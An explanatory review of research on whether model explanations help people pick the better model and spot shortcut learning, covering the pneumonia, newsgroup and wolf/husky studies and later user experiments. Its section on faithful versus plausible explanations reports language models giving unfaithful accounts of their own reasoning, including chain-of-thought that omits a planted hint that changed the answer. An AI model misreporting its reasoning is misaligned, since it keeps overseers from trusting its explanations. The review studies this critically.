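# Do explanations help people choose between AI models and improve them?

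## Why the more accurate model can be the worse choice

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a task from examples, such as X-rays with a diagnosis attached or messages that someone has sorted by topic. Before deploying a model, its developers usually measure its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples set aside from the same source as the training data. People choosing between models tend to pick the one with the highest test accuracy. But the people who will rely on the model care about its accuracy in use, the share of correct answers on the data it receives once deployed. The two figures can differ, and researchers have proposed using explanations to notice when they will. In this field, an explanation is anything a person sees as an account of why a model gave an answer or how it works.

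Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, name three uses for explanations: choosing between models, improving a flawed model, and deciding whether to act on a particular prediction. They describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate with the diagnosis. A model that relied on the ID number would score well on the test but be useless for new patients. Nobody would spot this from the score, but a list of the features behind each prediction would include the ID number.

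### Shortcuts, and why the usual test misses them

The ID number is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not when the model is in use. This is also called a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example, in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned to use their position instead of their shape.

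A larger test set would not have helped. Developers normally make a test set by shuffling one collection of data and splitting it, so any feature that goes with the right answer in the training part does so about as often in the test part. Test accuracy estimates how often the model is right on data from the same source as that collection. More test cases make this estimate more precise, but they don't show how accurate the model is on the data in use. In the stars-and-moons data, shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) are at least three features that each separate the classes. A model using any one of them would pass the test. Only pictures that break the usual pattern, such as a big moon or a star in the wrong corner, can show which one it uses.

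A shortcut can also raise a model's test score, so the model that scores better can be the worse one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) produced this effect deliberately in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai Hospital and half from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and trained a model on the chest X-rays of each group. In one group, 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia. In another, the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, so about 99% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. The models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (random guessing gives 0.5). On new X-rays from the same two hospitals, the model trained on the lopsided group scored 0.899 and the model trained on the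 balanced group scored 0.739. On X-rays from a third hospital network, in Indiana, the lopsided group's model scored 0.641 and the balanced group's model scored 0.732.

Anyone choosing by the first pair of numbers would have picked the lopsided model. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images were pneumonia cases, so it is uncertain which model is better there, but the fall from 0.899 to 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance.

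The model with the higher test accuracy is still usually the right choice. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on ordinary test sets and on data from shifted sources, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, and found that the two accuracies usually rise together. But Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found exceptions in tissue slides from several hospitals and in four of five other datasets. They also think earlier studies missed such cases by comparing too narrow a range of models. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) describes the same problem in more recent models built to grade answers about images. These models did well on same-source tests by using cues from the text alone, but did poorly on data from elsewhere.

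### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the answer. For a diagnosis of flu, it might give "sneeze" and "headache" positive scores and "no fatigue" a negative one. For an image, the scores form a heat map, known as a saliency map. Zech and colleagues made heat maps for a network they had trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient. This finding was real but could mislead, because the token was only one of many clues. In the NIH images, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would have left most of the shortcut in place.

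Feature attributions describe one answer at a time, while a person choosing a model wants to know about all of its answers. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows how unreliable it can be to generalize from one answer to the rest. In a model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, the word "memorable" had an attribution score of 0.48, but only 3.1% of more positive words scored at least that high.

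Concept scores measure how much a model's answers depend on a concept that the user has to think of first, such as stripes or a hospital's printed tag on an X-ray. Methods that find influential training examples rank the training data by its effect on a given prediction, so the user can see which past cases most affected it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested both, along with feature attribution.

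Some models, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few weights, are simple enough that people can read them directly and need no separate explanation. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a formula in which hundreds of features matter, even when they can see every weight.

Language models can also write reasons in ordinary prose. Researchers call these reasons a chain of thought when they come as a series of steps before the answer. Prose explanations are the easiest to read, but it is hard to know how useful they are.

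### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model relied on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the company Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation used something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That explanation is plausible because it describes the method taught in school, but it isn't faithful because it leaves out the lookup table.

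Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They add that when a model is called "inherently interpretable", meaning that it supposedly needs no separate explanation, that claim also has to be checked.

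One way to check a model's written reasons is to plant a hint and see whether the reasons mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. These percentages may therefore understate how often the reasoning is faithful.

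An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over text that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The map doesn't explain how the model reached its answer, but a person who trusts the model more when the map highlights words would make better decisions with it. So if people in an experiment decide better with explanations, that is evidence that the explanations help, but only weak evidence that they are faithful.

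### What it takes for switching to pay

In an example with made-up numbers, model A scores 95% on the test and model B scores 88%. B also scores 88% in use. A stays at 95% in use unless it relies on a shortcut, in which case it falls to 50%. To help someone choose between them, an explanation has to show whether A relies on a shortcut. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) produced an even larger drop. A model that could use colour reached about 99% in training but 14% once colour became misleading, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85% throughout.

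Let q be the chance that A relies on a shortcut. A user looks at an explanation of A and switches to B if it looks wrong. The user's hit rate, h, is how often they reject A when it is faulty. Their false alarm rate, f, is how often they reject A when it is sound. Each hit gains 38 points of accuracy (88 instead of 50), and each false alarm costs 7 (88 instead of 95). Compared with always taking A, the average gain is

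gain = q·h·0.38 − (1 − q)·f·0.07

Suppose that one A in ten is faulty, so q = 0.1.

| What the user does | h | f | Average accuracy in use | Gain over always taking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | 0 | 0 | 90.5% | 0 |
| Always takes B | 1 | 1 | 88.0% | −2.5 points |
| Switches, mostly for good reason | 0.8 | 0.3 | 91.7% | about +1.2 points |
| Switches, mostly for bad reason | 0.3 | 0.5 | 88.5% | about −2.0 points |
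| Never errs | 1 | 0 | 94.3% | +3.8 points |

The user in the fourth row is suspicious of A about half the time and would have done better without an explanation. With these numbers, switching helps only if the user rejects faulty models at least 1.7 times as often as sound ones. An explanation therefore has to help people tell faulty models from sound ones, not just make them distrust the model with the higher score. False alarms are also a practical worry, because Adebayo and colleagues found that feature attributions can point to a shortcut in a model that does not use it.

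Once q passes about 16%, always taking B beats always taking A, so a user can gain by rejecting every high scorer without looking. If half of the high scorers are faulty, that gain is 15.5 points. If all of them are faulty, f drops out of the formula. An experiment that shows people only faulty high scorers can therefore measure their hit rate, but it can't distinguish someone who spots faults from someone who rejects every high scorer.

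### Other ways to get the same information

Shortcuts can also be found without explanations, most obviously by testing the model on data from a different source, which is how Zech and colleagues caught the lopsided model. In the illustrative example, even a tiny test set would be enough. Someone could take 20 labelled cases at random from the place where the model will be used, and switch to B if A gets fewer than 16 of them right. A faulty A would fail this check more than 99% of the time and a sound A less than 1% of the time, so the check would capture nearly all of the possible 3.8-point gain. Few explanations could do as well. But the gap between a faulty and a sound A is huge in this example, and people often have to choose before they have any labelled cases from where the model will be used, or without knowing how the data will change later.

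Tests on new sources can also mislead, because a model's average accuracy can look fine when most of the patients there would be better off with a different model. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from several hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from another. Overall, models that were more accurate on the original systems' X-rays were also more accurate on the new ones (a correlation of 0.86). But in a subset of 55,000 new images, roughly three quarters of the total, the models that were more accurate on the original systems' X-rays tended to be less accurate (−0.60). The researchers had searched for a subset with this property, which makes its existence less surprising, but neither random subsets of the same size nor the hardest images showed the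 reversal.

Developers can also collect cases that go against a suspected shortcut, such as cows on a beach, and score models on those alone. This works badly when there are very few such cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that with only two in the validation data (the data used to choose among candidate models), a model can get both right by luck and be selected.

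Cases that contradict the shortcut can sometimes be found automatically, without anyone looking at an explanation. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied a fixed disturbance to a trained model's inputs and recorded which predictions flipped. Those for cases that contradict the shortcut flipped far more often than the rest. Kumar tried this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, and retrained the model with more weight on the flagged cases. Accuracy on the group of photographs the model classified worst rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

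## Experiments in which people choose between models

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They built an explanation method, LIME, and asked crowd workers to use its explanations to choose between two text classifiers. One classifier had higher test accuracy but did worse on new data, and most workers chose the other. Later experiments changed the models, the explanations or the question, and people often did much worse.

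### How LIME explains an answer

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works with any classifier because it only feeds the model inputs and records the outputs. To explain why a model put a message in a certain class, LIME follows four steps.

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the message by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output, such as the probability that the message is about atheism.
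3. It gives each copy a weight according to how close the copy is to the original. A copy that lacks one word counts for more than a copy that lacks most of them.
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the words present. Only a few words, say six, may have a score other than zero.

The explanation consists of those few words and their scores. For an image, LIME does the same with patches of similar pixels, which it greys out instead of deleting.

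In symbols, let x be the original message and z one of the copies. The model's output for the copy is f(z), and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy contains. LIME looks for the word scores w that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

where the sum runs over all the copies and at most K of the scores differ from zero. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression method that pushes most scores to zero, and then fits the scores of the words that remain.

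Suppose a model gives a message a 0.9 probability of being about atheism. Without the word "Posting" the probability falls to 0.3, without "atheist" it falls to 0.6, and without both it falls to 0. LIME would then score "Posting" at 0.6 and "atheist" at 0.3, and a reader would see that the model relies mostly on a word that has nothing to do with religion. In real models, the effects of removing words rarely add up so exactly, so LIME uses the closeness weights to fit its formula to texts similar to this one. The formula may be quite wrong about other texts.

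To check whether LIME's explanations are faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that could use at most ten words in any review. LIME found more than 90% of the words these models used. But the models were simple enough for the researchers to know which words those were, so the result is weaker evidence about large neural networks.

### Which answers to show

A person choosing a model only has time for a handful of explanations, so it matters which ones they see. Ribeiro and colleagues select them with a procedure called submodular pick, which looks for messages whose explanations together cover the words that matter most to the model. If W_ij is the size of word j's score in the explanation of message i, ignoring its sign, then the importance of word j is

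I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

and the coverage of a set V of messages is

c(V) = the sum of I_j over every word j that appears in the explanation of at least one message in V.

If the person will read B explanations, the aim is to find the B messages with the highest coverage. The small example below has four messages, and every word in their explanations has a score of 1. "Posting" appears in three of the explanations, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. "Host" and "God" each appear in two (importance 1.41), and "Re" and "church" each appear in one (importance 1).

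| Message | Words in its explanation | Coverage on its own | Coverage it adds to message 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| 2 | Posting, Host, Re | 4.15 | – |
| 3 | Posting, God | 3.15 | 1.41 |
| 4 | God, church | 2.41 | 2.41 |

With room for two messages, the procedure picks message 2 first because it covers the most. It then picks message 4, which covers the least on its own but adds the most new words, while message 1 would add none.

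With hundreds of messages there are too many possible sets to check, so the procedure builds the set one message at a time, each time choosing the message that adds the most coverage. A message never adds more coverage as the set grows, which is what "submodular" means here. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. But words that matter in many messages count for more, so the chosen set can easily miss a shortcut that affects only a few messages.

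### A simulated choice

Before testing people, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user choosing between two models. They trained random forests (models that pool the votes of many decision trees) to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. To create shortcuts, they added ten fake words. In the data for training and scoring the models, each fake word appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In a separate set of reviews, which stood in for real use, it appeared in 10% of both. They trained forests until they had pairs whose scores were within 0.1% of each other but whose accuracy on the separate set differed by at least 5%, so the user could not tell from the scores which model was better.

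The simulated user read a few explanations for each model and stopped trusting any fake word that appeared in them. It then counted how many of each model's answers depended on the distrusted words, and chose the model with fewer. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than a simpler "greedy" method, which deletes the most influential words one by one until the model's answer changes. Submodular pick also helped, mainly when the user saw only a few explanations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers*, reran the simulation with a variant of LIME that also scores pairs of words, so that "not" and "bad" can each count as negative alone but positive together. The variant did about as well as LIME.

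The simulated user recognises every fake word, while a real person has to work out which words to distrust. The simulation therefore tests whether the explanations contain the information a user needs, but not whether people can find it.

### The newsgroup experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues used posts from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism. Some words in the posts indicate which group they came from for reasons unrelated to the subject. "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are from the atheism group. The names of frequent posters, such as "Keith", also indicate the group. The researchers trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a cleaned version, from which they had removed many of these words by hand. They collected 819 web pages about each subject to estimate how accurate the classifiers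 would be in use.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned very little about religion.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They knew the basics about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker looked at six posts, with up to six important words for each classifier shown side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. There were four groups of 100 workers, one for each combination of explanation method (LIME or greedy) and way of choosing the posts (at random or by submodular pick).

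All four groups did well. Workers did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and better with examples chosen by submodular pick than with examples chosen at random. Ribeiro and colleagues found that 89% of the workers who had both LIME and submodular pick chose the cleaned classifier. With 100 workers, the margin of error on that figure is about six percentage points.

This is good evidence that people with no technical training can use explanations to spot a crude shortcut, but weaker evidence that explanations help people choose models in general.

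The classifier with the higher test accuracy was the faulty one for every participant. The experiment therefore measured the workers' hit rate but not their false alarm rate. The classifiers' own accuracies give an idea of how much this matters. Rejecting the original classifier gained 11.7 points on the web pages. If it had been sound and had kept its lead of 5.4 points in use, rejecting it would have cost those 5.4 points. Suppose that one high scorer in ten is faulty, as in the earlier example. With a hit rate of 89%, people would then gain from switching only if

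0.1 × 0.89 × 11.7 > 0.9 × f × 5.4

which means a false alarm rate, f, below about 21%. If more than about a third of high scorers were faulty, switching would pay whatever the false alarm rate. The experiment gives no way of telling whether the workers would have stayed under 21%. Someone who always picks the classifier whose words sound more religious would have chosen correctly here, but would also reject a sound classifier that relied on odd-looking words that happen to be reliable.

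All 400 workers also judged the same two classifiers. We can learn a lot from the experiment about how people respond to this pair, but it tested only one pair of models.

The workers saw posts and explanations, but Ribeiro and colleagues do not report showing them the accuracy figures. They point out that test accuracy would have led to the wrong choice, but this compares the workers with a rule ("take the higher score"), not with people who had seen the scores. A person who sees 94.0% next to 88.6% might well decide that "Posting" must be a useful word after all, so the experiment doesn't show people overruling a score. It also had no group that chose without explanations. The paper's wolf-and-husky test did compare people's judgements before and after explanations, but it involved only one model.

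The lack of a control group that saw no explanations is probably the least serious of these problems. The researchers randomised which classifier appeared on which side, so a worker who guessed would have been right half the time. Seeing only the classifiers' answers wouldn't have helped, because the faulty classifier made fewer mistakes on newsgroup posts. It is hard to see how 89% of the workers could have chosen correctly without getting most of their information from the explanations.

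### Belief bias

The newsgroup choice may also have been unusually easy. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) point out in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that one classifier relied on words that a person would use and the other clearly did not. The workers could have picked the first classifier just because it relied on the same words they would.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. For example, the argument "birds are animals, no animal can fly, so birds can't fly" is logically valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats. Time pressure makes the bias stronger, and crowd workers have a financial reason to hurry.

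To see how much the bias matters, González and colleagues varied how different the two models were. Their models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages by picking out a stretch of text. They scored the models by F1, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. A perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.79, and a smaller one scored about 0.2 lower. A third scored only 0.17, because the researchers had trained it to return the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared.

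Participants saw the same question and passage twice, once for each model. Each version highlighted the ten words that most influenced that model. Participants then chose the model they thought would perform better. The 48 participants each made 30 choices. The highlights came from one of two feature attribution methods. Gradients measure how much the model's output would change if a word's numerical representation changed slightly. Integrated gradients add up many such measurements along a path from a blank input to the real one.

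| The best model against | Correct choices with gradients | Correct choices with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| The very poor model | 89% | 95% |
| The middling model | 85% | 52% |

Both methods worked well against the very poor model, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. People with integrated gradients did no better than chance against the middling model, even though the gap between the models was still large. An experiment with only the very poor model would have made integrated gradients look slightly better than the other method.

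Each cell of the table is based on only about 12 people. The significance test compared average results for each question, so it doesn't fully account for differences between participants. Still, a gap of 33 points is too large to dismiss easily.

The participants also wrote down how they thought the worse model would fail. When they compared the best model with the middling one using integrated gradients, about half of their comments complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with only about 15% using gradients. But integrated gradients may have been more faithful, and the models may really have relied on words that seem irrelevant to a person. If so, people did badly because the explanations were faithful but not plausible. González and colleagues leave this open, and suggest that engineers might get more out of the same highlights.

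The high success rates may also overstate how much the explanations helped. The highlights marked the words that most influenced where the model's answer started and ended, so they often included the answer itself. Some participants wrote that one model was right and the other was wrong, which suggests that they were judging the answers rather than the reasons behind them. A person can do that without an explanation, by reading each model's answer.

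A second experiment by González and colleagues suggests that explanations can partly overcome belief bias. They asked 123 people to predict a model's answer, whether or not it was correct, and showed them the model's real answer after each guess. Without explanations, people predicted the very poor model's answer only 16% of the time. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, as if they still expected the model to answer as they would. They predicted the model's answer 58% of the time with integrated gradients and 69% with gradients.

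The highlights helped people understand a model that behaves nothing like a person, at least when they received regular feedback. This improvement may again come partly from highlights that revealed the answer. When the researchers added misleading sentences to the passages, which fooled the best model more than they would fool a person, belief bias returned. People shown gradients gave the correct answer 60% of the time but predicted the model's answer only 49% of the time.

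### A comparison with people who saw no explanations

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) included a group that chose between two models without seeing any explanations. Their participants had some experience of machine learning. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains in photographs, but the researchers had trained one of them on photographs of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses or trains, so it had mostly learned to detect cars.

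Every participant first studied 32 example photographs, with each model's answer and confidence. They then answered 15 questions. In 12, they chose which model was more likely to be right about a particular photograph. In the other three, they chose which model a company should use at a station if it mainly wanted to avoid false positives or false negatives. Only these three resembled a real decision about which model to deploy.

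Some participants saw saliency maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many slightly noisy copies of an image, or from Grad-CAM, which shows the regions that most affected the later layers of the network. Others saw an "oracle" map that the researchers drew using simple rules to reveal the answer. When a model detected a bus or train, the oracle map highlighted a vehicle if there was one. When the model detected nothing, the map highlighted another object. When both models gave the same answer, the more confident model had the brighter map. For each kind of map, one group saw the maps only on the 32 examples, and another group also saw them on the questions.

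| Explanation | Correct, with maps on the examples only | Correct, with maps on the questions too |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without explanations got 67.8% right. None of the six groups with explanations differed significantly from that after correction for six comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.0083. The group that saw SmoothGrad maps on the questions came closest (p = 0.010), but it did worse than people without explanations. SmoothGrad produced both the best and the worst results, which suggests that the results were noisy.

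The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Im and colleagues recruited 43 people and excluded one, which left about six in each group. A difference therefore had to reach about 18 points to count as significant, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 10 points. The experiment was probably even less precise than this suggests, because the reported margins of error are about what one would expect from 90 independent answers, but the answers came from six people who gave 15 each.

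The oracle result is still discouraging, because the oracle map held more information about the right choice than any real saliency map is likely to. People's written comments afterwards suggest why it didn't help more. Of the 12 people who saw oracle maps, 5 mentioned that one of the models mistook cars for buses and trains, compared with 1 of the 6 who saw no explanations and 3 of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. So the oracle maps probably drew attention to the fault, but knowing about it wasn't enough to answer questions about individual photographs. People also interpreted the maps in very different ways, even though the rules behind them were simple.

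The saliency maps also seem to have distracted people from a simple pattern. In another task, participants had to predict whether one model would change its answer after part of a photograph was blurred. If the model had found no bus or train in the original, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the six people without explanations mentioned this, but only 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. Some of the others proposed elaborate theories, such as that the model looked for streaks of similar colour. However, the groups with maps did not differ significantly from the group without them in how many predictions they got right.

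Another difference from the newsgroup experiment may explain part of the poor results. The people in this study had watched both models work on 32 photographs, so they already had a fair idea of how often each was right and when it failed. An explanation could help only if it added something they hadn't learned from the models' behaviour. The newsgroup workers saw only six posts, on which the classifiers would usually have given the same answer, so nearly everything they could learn about how the two differed came from the highlighted words.

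### When both models give the same answer

Researchers can make sure that people are judging the models' reasons by using only cases on which the models agree. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, did this with two pairs of neural networks. One pair classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The good network had an F1 score (a measure of how well it assigned texts to the right class) of 0.90, and the poor one, whose training the researchers had stopped early, had 0.81. The other pair sorted abstracts of scientific articles into computer science, mathematics and physics. The good network scored 0.94 and the poor one 0.85, because the poor one had learned from only a narrow topic within each subject.

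Participants saw one text at a time, with the three words or phrases that mattered most to each network, and chose the more reasonable network. A confident correct choice added 1 point to the explanation method's score, and an unconfident one added 0.5. Wrong choices subtracted the same amounts, and no preference scored 0. The researchers compared seven explanation methods, including LIME, with two that highlighted text at random.

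On the Amazon reviews, none of the methods was clearly better than random highlighting. The best method had an average score of 0.07, compared with 0.02 for random highlighting. Participants who judged the same text hardly agreed with each other. On the scientific abstracts, two methods that highlighted phrases scored 0.24 and 0.22 when both networks were right. A score of 0.24 is equivalent to everyone answering confidently and 62% choosing correctly. When both networks were wrong, no method was clearly better than the others.

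LIME, which had done very well in the newsgroup experiment, scored −0.02 on the reviews and 0.03 on the abstracts. The task was harder, partly because people judged from one text instead of six and saw three words instead of six. Probably more important, the poor networks had no obvious shortcut. A network whose training stopped early or covered too few topics may rely on much the same words as a good network but weight them less well, and a list of the top three words doesn't show that difference.

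In another task in the same study, people saw only the highlighted words and guessed which class the network had chosen. LIME was the best of the nine methods, with average scores of about 0.7. So the words it highlighted were a good guide to the networks' answers, but they did not help people tell which network was better.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also noticed that people were swayed by features of the explanations that had little to do with the networks. When two explanations seemed about equally sensible, people tended to prefer the one with more highlighted text. This worked against one method based on decision trees, which often highlighted less text for the better network. Some participants also said they had marked a network down because a highlighted phrase ran from one sentence into the next. In real use, such preferences could lead someone to pick a model for how its explanations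 look.

### Talking about explanations first

People may choose badly because they don't understand the explanations, in which case answering their questions should help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, tested this with 60 people from various disciplines, none of whom had been involved in research on explanations. The participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The classifiers were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% accurate on a standard set of photographs. The participants saw five images on which all three gave the same answer, so only the explanations differed.

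After a first round of choices, the researchers split the participants into three groups. One discussed an example explanation with EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had trained for this purpose. Another talked to LLaVA-1.5, the general-purpose chatbot on which EMCEE is based. The third group spent 15 minutes reading about the explanation on their own. Then everyone chose again. Each participant saw one kind of feature attribution throughout: LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, or SHAP, which uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for an answer among the parts of the image.

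| Explanation | Correct before | After reading alone | After LLaVA-1.5 | After EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 44% | 52% |
| Grad-CAM | 76–80% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 20–24% | 24% | 28% | 44% |
| SHAP | 44–48% | 48% | 60% | 80% |

The share of correct choices, averaged over the four kinds of explanation, rose by 21 percentage points after a conversation with EMCEE, 8 after one with LLaVA-1.5 and 2 after reading without a conversation. Each combination of group and explanation had only five people, so the figures for individual combinations are very uncertain. But the EMCEE group improved most with all four kinds of explanation, and the difference between the groups' improvements was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

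The kind of explanation mattered even more than the conversation. People who had just seen Grad-CAM maps for the first time did about as well as, or better than, people who had discussed any other kind with EMCEE. People shown integrated gradients, which had also done badly in the harder comparison by González and colleagues, at first did worse than chance.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose images on which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations, because they wanted to measure whether people understood the explanations. They acknowledge that feature attributions aren't always faithful and don't always contain information that helps with the choice. On other images, a person who understood the explanations just as well might choose the wrong classifier, so these results are weak evidence about whether explanations reveal the better model in practice.

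The example explanation that people discussed or read about also came from the most accurate classifier. Participants could have learned what its maps tend to look like and then looked for similar ones in the second round. This can't fully explain the improvement, because the people who read on their own had the same opportunity and barely improved. But a chatbot that describes a map in detail might make similar maps easier to recognise.

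Trust rose along with performance, though not always in proportion. After people talked to EMCEE about integrated gradients, their average trust in the explanations rose from 3.85 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale, but they still chose the wrong classifier more than half the time.

### Hit rates and false alarm rates

The newsgroup experiment was the only one in which the model with the higher test score was less accurate on data from a new source. In the experiments by González and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, the right choice was always the model with the higher score, so anyone who chose another model was rejecting a higher-scoring one with no known flaw. How often people made this mistake is a rough measure of the false alarm rate, which the newsgroup experiment couldn't provide.

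In the experiment with Wikipedia passages, people rejected the best model 5% to 11% of the time when the alternative was very poor. When the alternative was middling, which is closer to the choice a developer usually faces, they rejected the best model 15% of the time with gradients and 48% of the time with integrated gradients. The break-even rate in the newsgroup example was about 21%, assuming one in ten high-scoring models is faulty. At 15%, switching models because of an explanation would help slightly, and at 48% it would do more harm than good. With the image classifiers, people rejected the best model 8% to 80% of the time, but they had two wrong options instead of one.

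These figures come from different tasks, models and explanation methods, so combining them gives only a rough guide. An explanation method with a low false alarm rate on one task may not have a hit rate of 89% on another. An experiment could measure both rates at once by giving people many pairs of models, with the higher-scoring model relying on a shortcut in some pairs and being sound in others.

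It would also have to show people the scores, because someone choosing a model in practice would normally have them. People who know that one model scored higher would probably be slower to reject it. That would reduce both false alarms and hits, and the experiments described here don't show which would fall more.

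## Experiments in which people look for a fault in a model

People often have only one model and must decide whether anything is wrong with it. This can be harder than choosing between two models, because they have no second set of explanations to compare with the first. Researchers usually study this task by deliberately planting faults in a model, so that they know what people should find. Whether people find a planted fault seems to depend heavily on how visible it is and whether they already suspect it.

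### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. In the 20 training photographs they chose, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, which were wrong only for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent readers judged whether each student had mentioned snow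 or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, but the rise from 12 to 25 is too large to be due to chance. At least 13 students must have started mentioning snow, and at most two can have stopped. The fall in trust is less certain because the published totals don't show how many students lost trust and how many gained it. If seven lost trust and none gained it, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.02), but if ten lost it and three gained it, the result would not be statistically significant (p = 0.09).

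A bigger problem is that the experiment had no control group. The students had more time with the photographs the second time, and being asked again how the classifier worked may have suggested that they had missed something. These effects probably don't account for the whole change, but without a group that saw the photographs twice and got no explanations, we can't tell how much they contributed.

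The fault was also easy to spot. Half of the ten photographs had snow in them, both mistakes suggested that the model was relying on snow, and 12 students noticed this without any help. As in the newsgroup experiment, the results include a hit rate (63% before the explanations and 89% after) but no false alarm rate.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger experiment with wolves and huskies, which had 242 participants and included the control groups missing from the earlier one. Participants had to predict the biased model's answers, so those who assumed that it relied on the animal would do badly. One control group saw no explanations. Another saw maps of whatever stands out to the eye in a photograph, regardless of what the model uses, to test whether any extra picture would help by making people pay more attention. People who saw these maps predicted the answers less accurately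 than people who saw none. Extra attention therefore probably doesn't explain much of the students' improvement, although predicting a model's answers is a different task from deciding whether to trust it.

### Which faults show up in saliency maps

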